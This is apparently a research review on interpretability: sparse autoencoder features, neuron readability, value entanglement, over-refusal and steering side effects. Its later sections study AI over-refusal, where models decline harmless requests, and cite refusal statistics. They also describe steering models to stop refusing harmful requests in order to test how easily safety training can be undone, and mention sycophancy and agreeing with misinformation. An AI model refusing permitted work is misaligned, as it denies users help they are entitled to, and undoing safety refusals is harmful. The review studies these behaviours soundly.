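Training produces features that are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such texts per feature. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then received the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The feature's interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions.

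This score hardly tests the boundary between near-synonyms. The 50 texts that don't make the feature fire are random passages, and few would involve anyone trying to influence someone. Suppose a feature fires only on manipulation but gets the label "trying to influence someone". The second copy would accept all 50 manipulative texts and reject nearly all the random ones, for a score close to 100%. If the random passages were replaced with examples of honest persuasion, the second copy would accept those too and score only 50%.

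A label can also be too narrow, because the texts that activate a feature most strongly may not be typical. Anthropic researchers reported a "secrecy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature with that label could also activate weakly on a patient's undisclosed diagnosis, which would not show up in a list of top texts about hidden plots.

### Splitting and absorption

Even a feature with an accurate label may cover only part of a concept. In *feature splitting*, an SAE spreads one concept over several features. Instead of one feature for manipulation, for example, it might have one each for guilt trips, false urgency and flattery. The number of features per concept depends partly on the SAE. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) cites work by Leask and colleagues showing that no set of basic features stays the same across dictionary sizes, so counting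 features is a poor way to count a model's concepts.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A general feature stays off in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature has taken them over. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents manipulation and guilt along perpendicular directions, and a guilt trip has 3 units of manipulation and 4 of guilt. Two separate features need a total strength of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single guilt-trip feature along the combined direction needs only $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the SAE gets a lower loss by using the guilt-trip feature and keeping the manipulation feature off.

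The manipulation feature would then fire on gaslighting and false urgency but miss guilt trips. Its label would still look right, since every text that makes it fire is manipulative. A charity that used this feature to screen its fundraising letters would approve the ones that rely on guilt, even though the model represents guilt trips as manipulative.

### Two features or one

Even if an SAE contains one feature labelled "persuasion" and another labelled "manipulation", they could be two pieces of a single concept of influence, split by the genre of the texts. They could also track only the words themselves. The crossed stories about Dana, the charity worker, would reveal this, because the features' activation would then depend on the neighbour's remark and not on whether Dana hid her job.

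Finding only one shared feature is just as inconclusive. In the toy example, the shared feature reconstructed both averages as (4.5, 4.5), which left the difference between them in the reconstruction error. The model's activations were still (5, 4) and (4, 5), and a probe could distinguish them.

Several features together can also represent a distinction. Suppose one feature fires on any attempt to influence someone and another fires on hidden identities. Both will fire when Dana poses as a donor, but only the first will fire when she is open about her job. The model would then have separated the two cases even though no single feature in the dictionary represents manipulation. Researchers who find a shared feature should therefore train a probe on the original activations before concluding that the model has merged the concepts.

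### Five moral foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) combined SAE features with directions built from labelled texts. They used a psychological theory that divides morality into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they took the difference in means between its roughly 200 one-sentence scenarios and breaches of mere social convention. They did this in 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

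SAEs were available for four of the models. At every fourth layer, Yu and colleagues picked the ten features whose dictionary directions had the highest cosine similarity with each foundation's direction. GPT-5.1 described each feature based on the texts that activated it most in a sample of 50,000 web documents. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features for care included one for physical suffering and one for emotional distress, while those for authority covered government regulation and roles in a hierarchy. No feature got a confident label for loyalty in any of the four models. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited sample of documents and don't think the models lack the concept.

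Loyalty and authority are the closest to near-synonyms of the concepts in this study, and the models barely separated them. Yu and colleagues took Reddit posts that people had labelled with a single moral foundation. For each pair of foundations, they measured how far apart the two groups of posts lay along the direction between those foundations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sanctity and authority were 0.82 standard deviations apart, but loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. Across all 14 models, loyalty and authority were at most 0.27 apart.

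Single foundations were also difficult to separate from the non-moral baseline. In the base models, the median AUROC at the best layer was only 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty. The directions came from short, tidy scenarios but were tested on Reddit posts, so a probe trained on the posts might do better. Still, these results fit poorly with the study's broader conclusion that moral foundations have highly separable directions.

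The steering results look stronger. Yu and colleagues steered the models while they answered a moral questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5, using either a foundation's whole direction or the sum of its ten SAE features, scaled to length one. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose more steeply with steering strength when they used the SAE features.

That comparison uses only the score for the targeted foundation. A direction that made a model rate every moral statement more highly would also do well, so the result shows that steering strongly affects the targeted foundation, but not that it leaves the others unchanged. The concepts also still came from the labelled scenarios, because Yu and colleagues chose the features for their similarity to the whole direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the larger effect came with lower accuracy on a general-knowledge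 benchmark. Steering with SAE features at full strength reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for the whole direction. The loss in the other three models was 1.3 points or less.

An earlier comparison by Wu and colleagues, AxBench, had the opposite outcome. Simple baselines outperformed SAE steering, according to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's summary. The choice of features may explain some of the disagreement. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite Arad and colleagues' finding that the features that respond clearly to a concept are rarely the ones that strongly affect the output. Yu and colleagues selected features by direction instead of by the texts that activate them, and combined ten at a time.

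### A label for when, not what

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering along that feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this tests only one of many possible conditions. They varied the strength, steered several features at once and compared the results with those from steering along random directions.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B fired most strongly on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but…". If it caused disclaimers, steering against it should remove them and steering towards it should not. On questions like "Are you sentient?", steering far enough in either direction removed them:

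| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At a steering strength of +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with musings about contemplation and introspection. But most replies were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a check for recycled phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Gemma-2-2B also has a feature whose label mentions disclaimers. Steering against it reduced disclaimers from 97% of replies to 61% and raised the share of replies written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed as varied as before.

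Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch like this. This doesn't show that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text had usually become incoherent by the strengths where its style changed. Both SAEs also came from the base models, before chat training, which may have made the labels less accurate. Even so, a label based on the texts that activate a feature most describes when the feature fires, so the feature's effect has to be measured separately. Suppressing a "manipulation" feature might make a charity's letter sound less emotional but leave its false deadline in place.

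Steering one feature at a time can also hide what the model uses it for. Three of the Qwen features had directions nearly at right angles to each other, and suppressing any one of them at moderate strength left recipes and repair instructions intact. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed all three, 7 of 72 replies kept their layout but filled it with meaningless codes, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations equally. Five other sets of three features produced no such replies in 360 attempts. Suppressing a single feature with comparable distortion produced one in 90, so the evidence that the three features substitute for each other is weaker than the evidence that the effect isn't random damage. If features for guilt, urgency and deceit can substitute for each other in the same way, the model may use one of them even when suppressing it changes nothing.

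### How well would a random dictionary do?

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from features they chose. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on these activations. When every feature was equally common, three of the designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions, with one finding only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

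In a more realistic version where some features were much more common than others, TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other designs recovered 7–9%. They found almost exclusively the most frequent features, as we would expect from the arithmetic about competing for space. These SAEs would probably miss a distinction between persuasion and manipulation that matters in a small fraction of texts.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real models against versions with random parts. One version fixed the dictionary directions at random values. Another fixed the encoder weights, so that chance largely determined which texts made each feature fire. A third let the directions move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points. At best, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on three standard tests:

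- Interpretability scores were 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs.
- In sparse probing, which classifies texts using the feature that best fits a concept, accuracy was 0.69 against 0.72.
- In causal editing, such as changing which country a model places Paris in without changing the language spoken there, the score was 0.73 against 0.72.

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to about 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction originally perpendicular to it. With a completely fixed dictionary, the causal editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learned directions seem to help with causal editing. The sparse probing result is more worrying, because the fixed dictionary matched a trained SAE at 0.70 in one setting.

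With so many features, one is likely to separate two small sets of texts by chance. Suppose researchers compare 10 persuasive texts with 10 manipulative ones, and each of 73,728 features ranks the 20 texts independently and at random. A given feature has a 2 in 184,756 chance of ranking all the texts of one kind above all the others, and the chance that at least one feature does so is about 55%. With 20 texts of each kind, that chance falls to about one in a million. Using more texts would therefore rule out pure luck, but a feature that separated them might still be tracking genre or vocabulary.

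Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A new SAE design that clearly beat the random versions would be better evidence that its features are real.

### Reading the neurons instead

Researchers began using SAEs partly because a model's own units seemed impossible to interpret. The feed-forward part of each layer contains thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed direction by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Many neurons appeared to respond to several unrelated things.

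In 2026, several groups argued that neurons are more readable than this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that describing a model's computation in terms of neurons is as sparse as describing it in terms of SAE features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that roughly 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, but cautioned that the figures depend on what counts as one thing.

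In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The model may still distinguish the two through other neurons, so a shared neuron is no better evidence of merged concepts than a shared SAE feature.

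All these figures concern *unrelated* concepts. A neuron that responded equally to honest appeals and guilt trips would probably count as representing one concept, influencing people, and would make the model's neurons look more specialized. Cammarata's main category includes neurons that also respond weakly to related concepts, such as a Donald Trump neuron that also fires on MAGA hats and people connected to him. A manipulation neuron that fires weakly on persuasion would fit this category too, though it might cause false alarms in a filter.

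Like the tests of SAE labels, the tests of neuron descriptions don't check whether they distinguish near-synonyms. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used written descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

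Larger models may separate near-synonyms that smaller models merge. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Some of the extra neurons could represent finer distinctions. When Cammarata trained image models of different sizes, the smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific cars. If language models develop in the same way, a small one might use one neuron for all influence where a large one has separate neurons for honest appeals and guilt trips. Researchers could check this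 by running the same matched stories through small and large models from one family.

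## Does overlap between concepts predict errors of judgement?

A small model with a single neuron for all kinds of influence wouldn't necessarily misjudge a charity's letter, since other neurons could still carry the difference. The claim that overlap inside a model goes with mistakes in its answers can be made in three strengths:

- *Co-occurrence*: a model whose representations of two concepts overlap also confuses them in its answers.
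- *Prediction*: the more the two overlap, from model to model or from case to case, the more often the answers confuse them.
- *Causation*: removing the overlap removes the confusion.

Finding both overlap and errors in a model proves little, since almost any model has some overlap at some layer and makes some mistakes. If overlap predicted errors, developers could measure it before releasing a model and learn where to expect mistakes. But poor training could produce both, so trying to improve a model's judgement by separating its concepts would be justified only if overlap caused the errors. Xu and colleagues found a weak correlation between disagreeing probes and varied answers, but it doesn't settle whether overlap predicts or causes errors, because it concerns indecision rather than error.

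### Three kinds of good

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models confuse moral goodness, correct grammar and economic value. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from attacking a crowd to donating a kidney, and made four versions of each with progressively more grammatical errors. In the worst version, "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" became "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." A second set varied the price of a background object across four levels instead of varying the grammar. For example, the nurse at the kidney donation might wear a $25 Casio watch or a $7,500 Omega. Each set has 68 sentences, and in both sets the morality of the action does not predict the grammar or the price.

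People kept morality and grammar apart. Separate groups of native English speakers rated the sentences for morality and for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10, and the average ratings had a correlation of 0.05. The garbled kidney sentence got 8.66 for morality and −7.00 for grammar. For economic value, Cho and colleagues used retail prices rather than human ratings as the standard, so people might also rate a watch lower if it appeared next to a crime.

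The models rated ten sentences at a time on one scale. In Qwen2.5 7B, the ratings for morality and grammar correlated at 0.46. The model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, while people rated it at 8.22. It rated the grammar of a sentence about spending retirement money on clean water for villages at 9.29. As Cho and colleagues quote it, that sentence contains an error ("saving" for "savings"), and people rated that version at 4.95.

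Price was worse. Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and at only 0.30 with the logarithm of the retail price, so they depended more on the deed than on the object. The results for other models varied widely:

| Model | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Price ratings and the model's moral ratings | Price ratings and retail price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
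| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, two closed models whose weights outsiders can't examine, passed the grammar test but failed the price test. Larger models from the same families passed both tests, and the much older GPT-3.5 failed both.

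Across models, though, the number of parameters had almost no correlation with the size of the confusion (0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price). Models from the same family tended to resemble each other, so Cho and colleagues suspect that the confusion depends on how each family was trained. But models within a family can still differ. In Gemma 3, the price confusion fell from 0.89 at 4 billion parameters to 0.34 at 12 billion and 0.14 at 27 billion, while the grammar confusion barely changed.

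The confusion ran in only one direction. The models judged a correct sentence to be ungrammatical when it described something cruel, but bad grammar didn't make them judge a kidney donation as less generous. Every chat model's moral ratings correlated at 0.91 or more with people's, and hardly at all with grammar or price.

Pleasantness, rather than morality, could cause these errors, since good deeds are usually pleasant to read about and crimes are not. Cho and colleagues checked this with morally neutral sentences about pleasant and unpleasant events, such as a hot bath and a decomposing rat. In the 11 models that had confused morality with grammar, pleasantness correlated much more weakly with the grammar ratings than morality did (0.18 against 0.37 on average). But in Qwen2.5 7B, pleasantness correlated with the price ratings at 0.85, even more strongly than morality did. Another set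 of sentences combined good deeds with unpleasant circumstances and bad deeds with pleasant ones. In that set, morality still correlated with the price ratings at 0.46 after an adjustment for pleasantness, so morality and pleasantness probably both affect this model's price ratings.

### Do the errors follow the overlap?

Cho and colleagues computed the differences between the models' mean activations for virtuous and harmful actions, correct and incorrect sentences, and expensive and cheap objects. They scored all the test sentences along these directions and measured how strongly the scores correlated. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and grammar scores peaked at 0.75 across layers. The same model's ratings also confuse morality with grammar, so internal overlap and errors of judgement occur together in this model.

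There is less evidence that overlap predicts errors of judgement. Qwen3 32B's grammar ratings were as independent of morality as people's, even though a sentence's moral content affected its score along the model's grammar direction. Cho and colleagues suggest that large closed models may be similar, because their ratings didn't show the overlap but separate embedding models from OpenAI and Google (which turn a text into a single list of numbers) did. Later processing may correct the overlap before the model answers.

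Price gives a small test across three models, although the result depends on how one builds the price direction. Cho and colleagues first used branded goods, then replaced the brand names with generic descriptions:

| Model | Overlap, branded goods | Overlap, generic goods | Confusion in price ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

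Neither measure of overlap ranks the models in the same order as their errors do, and three models would be too few to establish a trend anyway. The prediction also depends on the layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, moral and price scores were positively correlated at layer 9 but had a correlation of −0.80 at layer 17. Someone who looked only at layer 17 would have predicted that the model overprices objects near crimes, but it underprices them.

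Cosine similarity is also limited because it is symmetric, whereas one concept can distort judgements of another without the reverse happening. Suppose a model represents and reads a sentence's moral value along (1, 0), but represents an object's price along (0, 1) and reads it along (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between the two directions used for reading is 0.6. If a watch worth 5 units appears alongside a good deed with a moral value of 5, the model reads its price as 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Alongside a bad deed with a value of −5, it reads the price as 0.6 × (−5) + 0.8 × 5 = 1. The moral scores remain 5 and −5 whatever the watch's price. From the cosine alone, we could infer that one of the two judgements might be wrong, but not which one.

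Errors can also disappear without any change to the model. When prompted to reason step by step before rating, none of those 11 models still confused morality with grammar to a significant degree, and only 4 of 19, including Qwen2.5 7B, still confused it with price. By contrast, adding example ratings to the prompt made the grammar confusion worse in 10 of the 11.

### Reversing the moral direction

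The best evidence for causation comes from changing the activations while the model rates sentences. Cho and colleagues began with ordinary ablation of the moral direction. This didn't reliably disrupt even the moral ratings, so they subtracted the component along that direction twice:

$$h' = h - 2\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

The first subtraction brings the component to zero and the second gives it the opposite sign, so an activation with 3 units of moral goodness ends up with −3.

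Reversing the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B raised the correlation between its price ratings and retail prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. (The 0.20 baseline is lower than the earlier 0.30, perhaps because this experiment used smaller samples.) Grammar ratings also moved closer to people's, and the results were similar in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B. Ratings of animal sizes and other unrelated qualities didn't change. Random damage to a model seldom makes it more accurate, so this is good evidence that the moral direction influences price ratings.

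Cho and colleagues describe the intervention as removing moral information, but a reversal doesn't remove anything. They suspect that the model may store morality redundantly. Suppose it holds two copies of a sentence's moral value $m$, and each adds half of $m$ to the price rating, on top of the true price $p$. The researchers' direction captures only one copy:

| Intervention | Price rating | Moral rating |
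|---|---|---|
| None | p + 0.5m + 0.5m = p + m | 0.5m + 0.5m = m |
| Delete one copy | p + 0.5m | 0.5m |
| Reverse one copy | p − 0.5m + 0.5m = p | −0.5m + 0.5m = 0 |

Reversal makes the price rating exactly right, but only because the two copies cancel out. The second copy still distorts the price as much as before. The second copy would also explain why deletion seemed to have no effect on the moral ratings. Deletion halves them, but the correlation stays the same because every rating shrinks by the same factor.

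In Qwen2.5 7B, the real intervention also damaged moral judgement, lowering the correlation with human moral ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. Removing only the overlap should have left that correlation intact. The experiment therefore shows that moral information interferes with price judgements, but not that the errors would go away if the model represented the two kinds of value separately.

### How far this applies to near-synonyms

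People call a kind deed, a correct sentence and an expensive watch "good", though the three have little else in common. Cho and colleagues think this shared word may be one source of the overlap, which was already present in models before any chat training. Persuasion and manipulation are close for a different reason, since both are attempts to influence someone. A model that confuses good deeds with good grammar therefore may or may not confuse persuasion with manipulation.

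If a model's general sense of good and bad affects its other judgements, it might separate persuasion from manipulation by how good the cause is. Researchers could test this by varying whether Dana's cause is good or bad, both in the stories where she hides her job and in those where she doesn't.

The human baseline would also be harder to interpret. A correlation of 0.05 is right for morality and grammar because the two are unrelated. But on some accounts of manipulation, wrongness is part of the definition, so people who rate wrong acts as more manipulative are not necessarily mistaken.

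### Refusing harmless requests

Harmful requests and requests that only sound harmful are a closer parallel, because they differ morally but share much of their vocabulary. *AOR-Bench* (2026) defines *over-refusal* as a model declining to help when a safe and plausible answer exists. For example, a model might refuse to translate an alarming sentence into French.

In such a refusal, the model might represent the request as harmful, or it might represent it as harmless and refuse anyway. The second is possible only if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this separation by reading activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn.

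The model refused some harmless requests. At the end of the request, its representations of these were close to those of harmless requests it answered, but by the end of the prompt they were close to those of harmful requests it refused. The model apparently represented these requests as harmless but still refused them. In Llama 2, the direction for harmfulness, taken from the end of the request, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the direction for refusal.

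Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two directions do different things. They gave the model a harmless request, then asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A commenter on the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may mainly promote words that express refusal. It is therefore doubtful that they found a decision to refuse. The two directions do differ, though, because if the refusal direction also represented harmfulness, adding it would have pushed the answer towards "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction to ordinary harmless requests also made the model refuse them, so the two are still connected.

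### Does similarity to harmful requests predict refusal?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained probes on three models to separate 100 malicious requests from 100 ordinary ones. The probes classified wrongly refused requests much as they did malicious ones, and the researchers concluded that the models can't effectively distinguish the two.

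But the probes read the last token of the input. If that token comes after the markers that close the user's message, it is where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal rather than harmfulness. The probes may therefore have detected that the model was about to refuse, in which case the overlap would be a sign of the error rather than an explanation for it. They may also have responded to alarming words, which the ordinary requests mostly lacked.

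Maskey, Dras and Naseem's *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compared the directions for rightful and wrongful refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, both measured relative to harmless requests that the model answered. The cosine between them was 0.41 at layer 17. This is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two estimates of the same direction would agree. Scherbakov and colleagues found similar cosines between estimates for a single concept when they used only eight stories per side. The value is also no lower than usual for different kinds of refusal, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports cosines mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 among the directions for 11 categories of refusal.

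Maskey and colleagues also found that the activations for wrongly refused requests lay among those for answered requests involving the same task, such as translation, and not among those for refused harmful requests. A probe could still class the wrongly refused requests as malicious if it relied on a small component of the activation and the task determined most of the rest. Another probe separated wrongful from rightful refusals almost perfectly from the first layer on, but the researchers warn that it may have relied on differences in wording, because the two kinds of request came from different datasets.

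To test prediction, the amount of overlap has to vary. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, varied it by training models to refuse harmful requests and then testing them on harmless versions of the same requests. A training example about stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet, for instance, became a question about retrieving documents from one legally. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time. These are the refusal rates for a version of Llama 3 that had rarely refused anything before:

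| Harmless request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the training example | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| First rewrite | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Second rewrite | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Third rewrite | 2.0% | 45.4% |

More similarity to harmful training examples therefore went with more wrongful refusals. The rewrites changed wording and meaning together, so we can't tell from the table alone which mattered. Xue and colleagues also measured similarity inside a trained Llama 2 and found that harmless requests it refused were closer to these harmless versions than requests it answered were. They again used the final token after refusal training, when refused requests may be similar because the model refuses them. Measuring similarity before the training and then checking which requests the trained model refuses would avoid this problem.

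Wording alone clearly affects whether models refuse. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that eight models often refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. They also built a direction from neutral to alarming words, and refusals fell more when the synonym moved the activation further towards the neutral end. The size of this movement therefore predicts refusals case by case to some extent, but the direction was built from activations just before the reply, so it may track refusal more than any belief about harm.

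In a second experiment, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita added one of ten especially alarming words to the end of harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than when they added neutral words. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have misread what the user wanted rather than confused harmless with harmful.

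There is less evidence on whether overlap causes these errors. Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 to answer 248 harmless versions of harmful requests, in place of about 22,000 ordinary instructions. The model refused 1.0% of school mathematics problems after training with the new examples, compared with 95.8% with the ordinary ones. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, it refused 59.2% instead of 99.9%, though it also became somewhat less reliable at refusing harmful requests. The training may have separated the representations, or it may have only changed how the model uses them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used overlap in their training, weighting harmful examples by their similarity to wrongly refused ones. They report a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but they also changed the context in which the model learned to refuse,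 so the improvement can't be attributed to the weighting alone.

### What is known about near-synonyms

None of the three claims has direct support for persuasion and manipulation or for privacy and secrecy, because no experiment covered here measured both the overlap and the errors for either pair. Co-occurrence holds only weakly for sincere and sycophantic agreement. Qwen3-30B barely separated the two in its early layers and often agreed with misinformation, but its later layers did separate them, so overlap is a poor explanation for those errors. For harmful and harmful-sounding requests, prediction has some support as well, but these requests are alike mainly in wording, not in meaning like persuasion and manipulation.

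Testing whether overlap predicts errors on a real pair of near-synonyms would be fairly easy. Researchers could measure the cosine between persuasion and manipulation in 20 open models, at a layer chosen in advance, and then have each model classify the stories about Dana. With 20 models, the correlation between cosine and error rate would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Within one model, they could also check whether it mislabels the manipulative stories whose activations lie closest to those of the persuasive ones. The activations should come from the end of the story, before the model sees the question, so that they don't already contain its answer.

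## Does overlap between concepts predict side effects of steering?

A charity might steer its model away from manipulation before asking it to write a fundraising letter. In the two-number toy model, this steering also removed most of the letter's persuasion, because the directions for manipulation and persuasion were so similar. The cosine similarity between two directions gives a simple prediction of the size of this side effect.

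### The arithmetic of side effects

Let $\hat{m}$ and $\hat{p}$ be the directions for manipulation and persuasion, both of length one. An activation's score for persuasion is $h \cdot \hat{p}$. Steering by $\alpha$ along manipulation changes that score by

$$(h + \alpha\hat{m}) \cdot \hat{p} - h \cdot \hat{p} = \alpha\,(\hat{m} \cdot \hat{p}) = \alpha \cos(\hat{m}, \hat{p})$$

If the cosine is 0.943, steering ten units away from manipulation lowers the persuasion score by 9.43. With a cosine of 0.1, the score would fall by only 1, and with a negative cosine it would rise.

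An obvious remedy is to remove the overlap by *projection*, which subtracts the part of the manipulation direction that lies along persuasion:

$$m_\perp = \hat{m} - (\hat{m} \cdot \hat{p})\,\hat{p}, \qquad \|m_\perp\| = \sqrt{1 - \cos^2(\hat{m}, \hat{p})}$$

If the manipulation and persuasion vectors have a cosine of 0.943, removing the persuasion component from a manipulation vector of length one leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.889} = 0.333$. This remainder is at right angles to persuasion, so steering along it doesn't change the persuasion score. But a step of length one in its direction changes the manipulation score by only 0.333, so it takes a step three times as long to match the effect of steering along the original manipulation vector.

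| Cosine | Side effect per unit step | Length left after projection | Step needed for the same effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 |

Longer steering steps do more general damage. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that, in a simplified language model, a small amount of steering increases prediction error in proportion to the square of its strength. The unsteered model already predicts its training data as well as it can, so steering it either way along a direction makes it worse. They found the same U-shaped curve around zero strength in experiments on eleven language models. By this rule, a step three times as long does about nine times the damage, if both steps are small and the model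 is equally sensitive to their directions.

The remaining third could also be mostly noise. Even with 128 stories per side, Scherbakov and colleagues' separate estimates of the same direction had cosines of only 0.91 to 0.93 with each other. Two directions with a measured cosine of 0.943 might therefore differ only because of estimation error, which the longer step would magnify.

### Why the prediction can fail

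The formula is exact only for scores at the steered layer, because later layers are nonlinear. In an earlier toy example, a nonlinear layer turned strong persuasion into manipulation even though the two concepts' directions were at right angles.

*Normalisation* can also cause side effects that the cosine between two concepts doesn't predict. Most transformers rescale an activation to a roughly fixed length before each attention or feed-forward part processes it. Suppose persuasion and honesty have perpendicular directions, and an activation has a persuasion component of 3 and an honesty component of 4. Rescaling (3, 4) to length one gives (0.6, 0.8). Adding 4.5 units of persuasion before rescaling gives (7.5, 4), which becomes (0.88, 0.47). The honesty component that reaches the next part is about 40% smaller, even though the cosine between the two directions is zero.

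Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that when steering is extremely strong, the added vector outweighs everything else and the output no longer depends on the prompt. At lower strengths, they found that the probabilities of most words rise, peak and then fall as steering gets stronger. In their simplified model, words unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than words that express it. A side effect could therefore appear at moderate strength and fade at higher strength, rather than grow steadily as the cosine predicts.

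A vector can also contain more than its name suggests. At very high strength, the sycophancy vector promoted "brilliant" and "superior" but also "absolutely", so it may mix praise with agreement. The lying vector promoted "truth", among other words.

Side effects can also be easy to miss. If steering raises the chance of a manipulative phrase from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a researcher who reads a few hundred letters will probably see no change.

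### Measuring side effects on 18 datasets

The largest set of measurements comes from *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026). They used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to hallucinate less, show less demographic bias, or stop refusing harmful requests. The last goal tests how easily someone could undo a model's safety training. They then measured the effects on 18 datasets, which cover these behaviours as well as reasoning, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

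If $y_d$ is a model's score on dataset $d$, and $n$ datasets lie outside the area that steering targets, their measure is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

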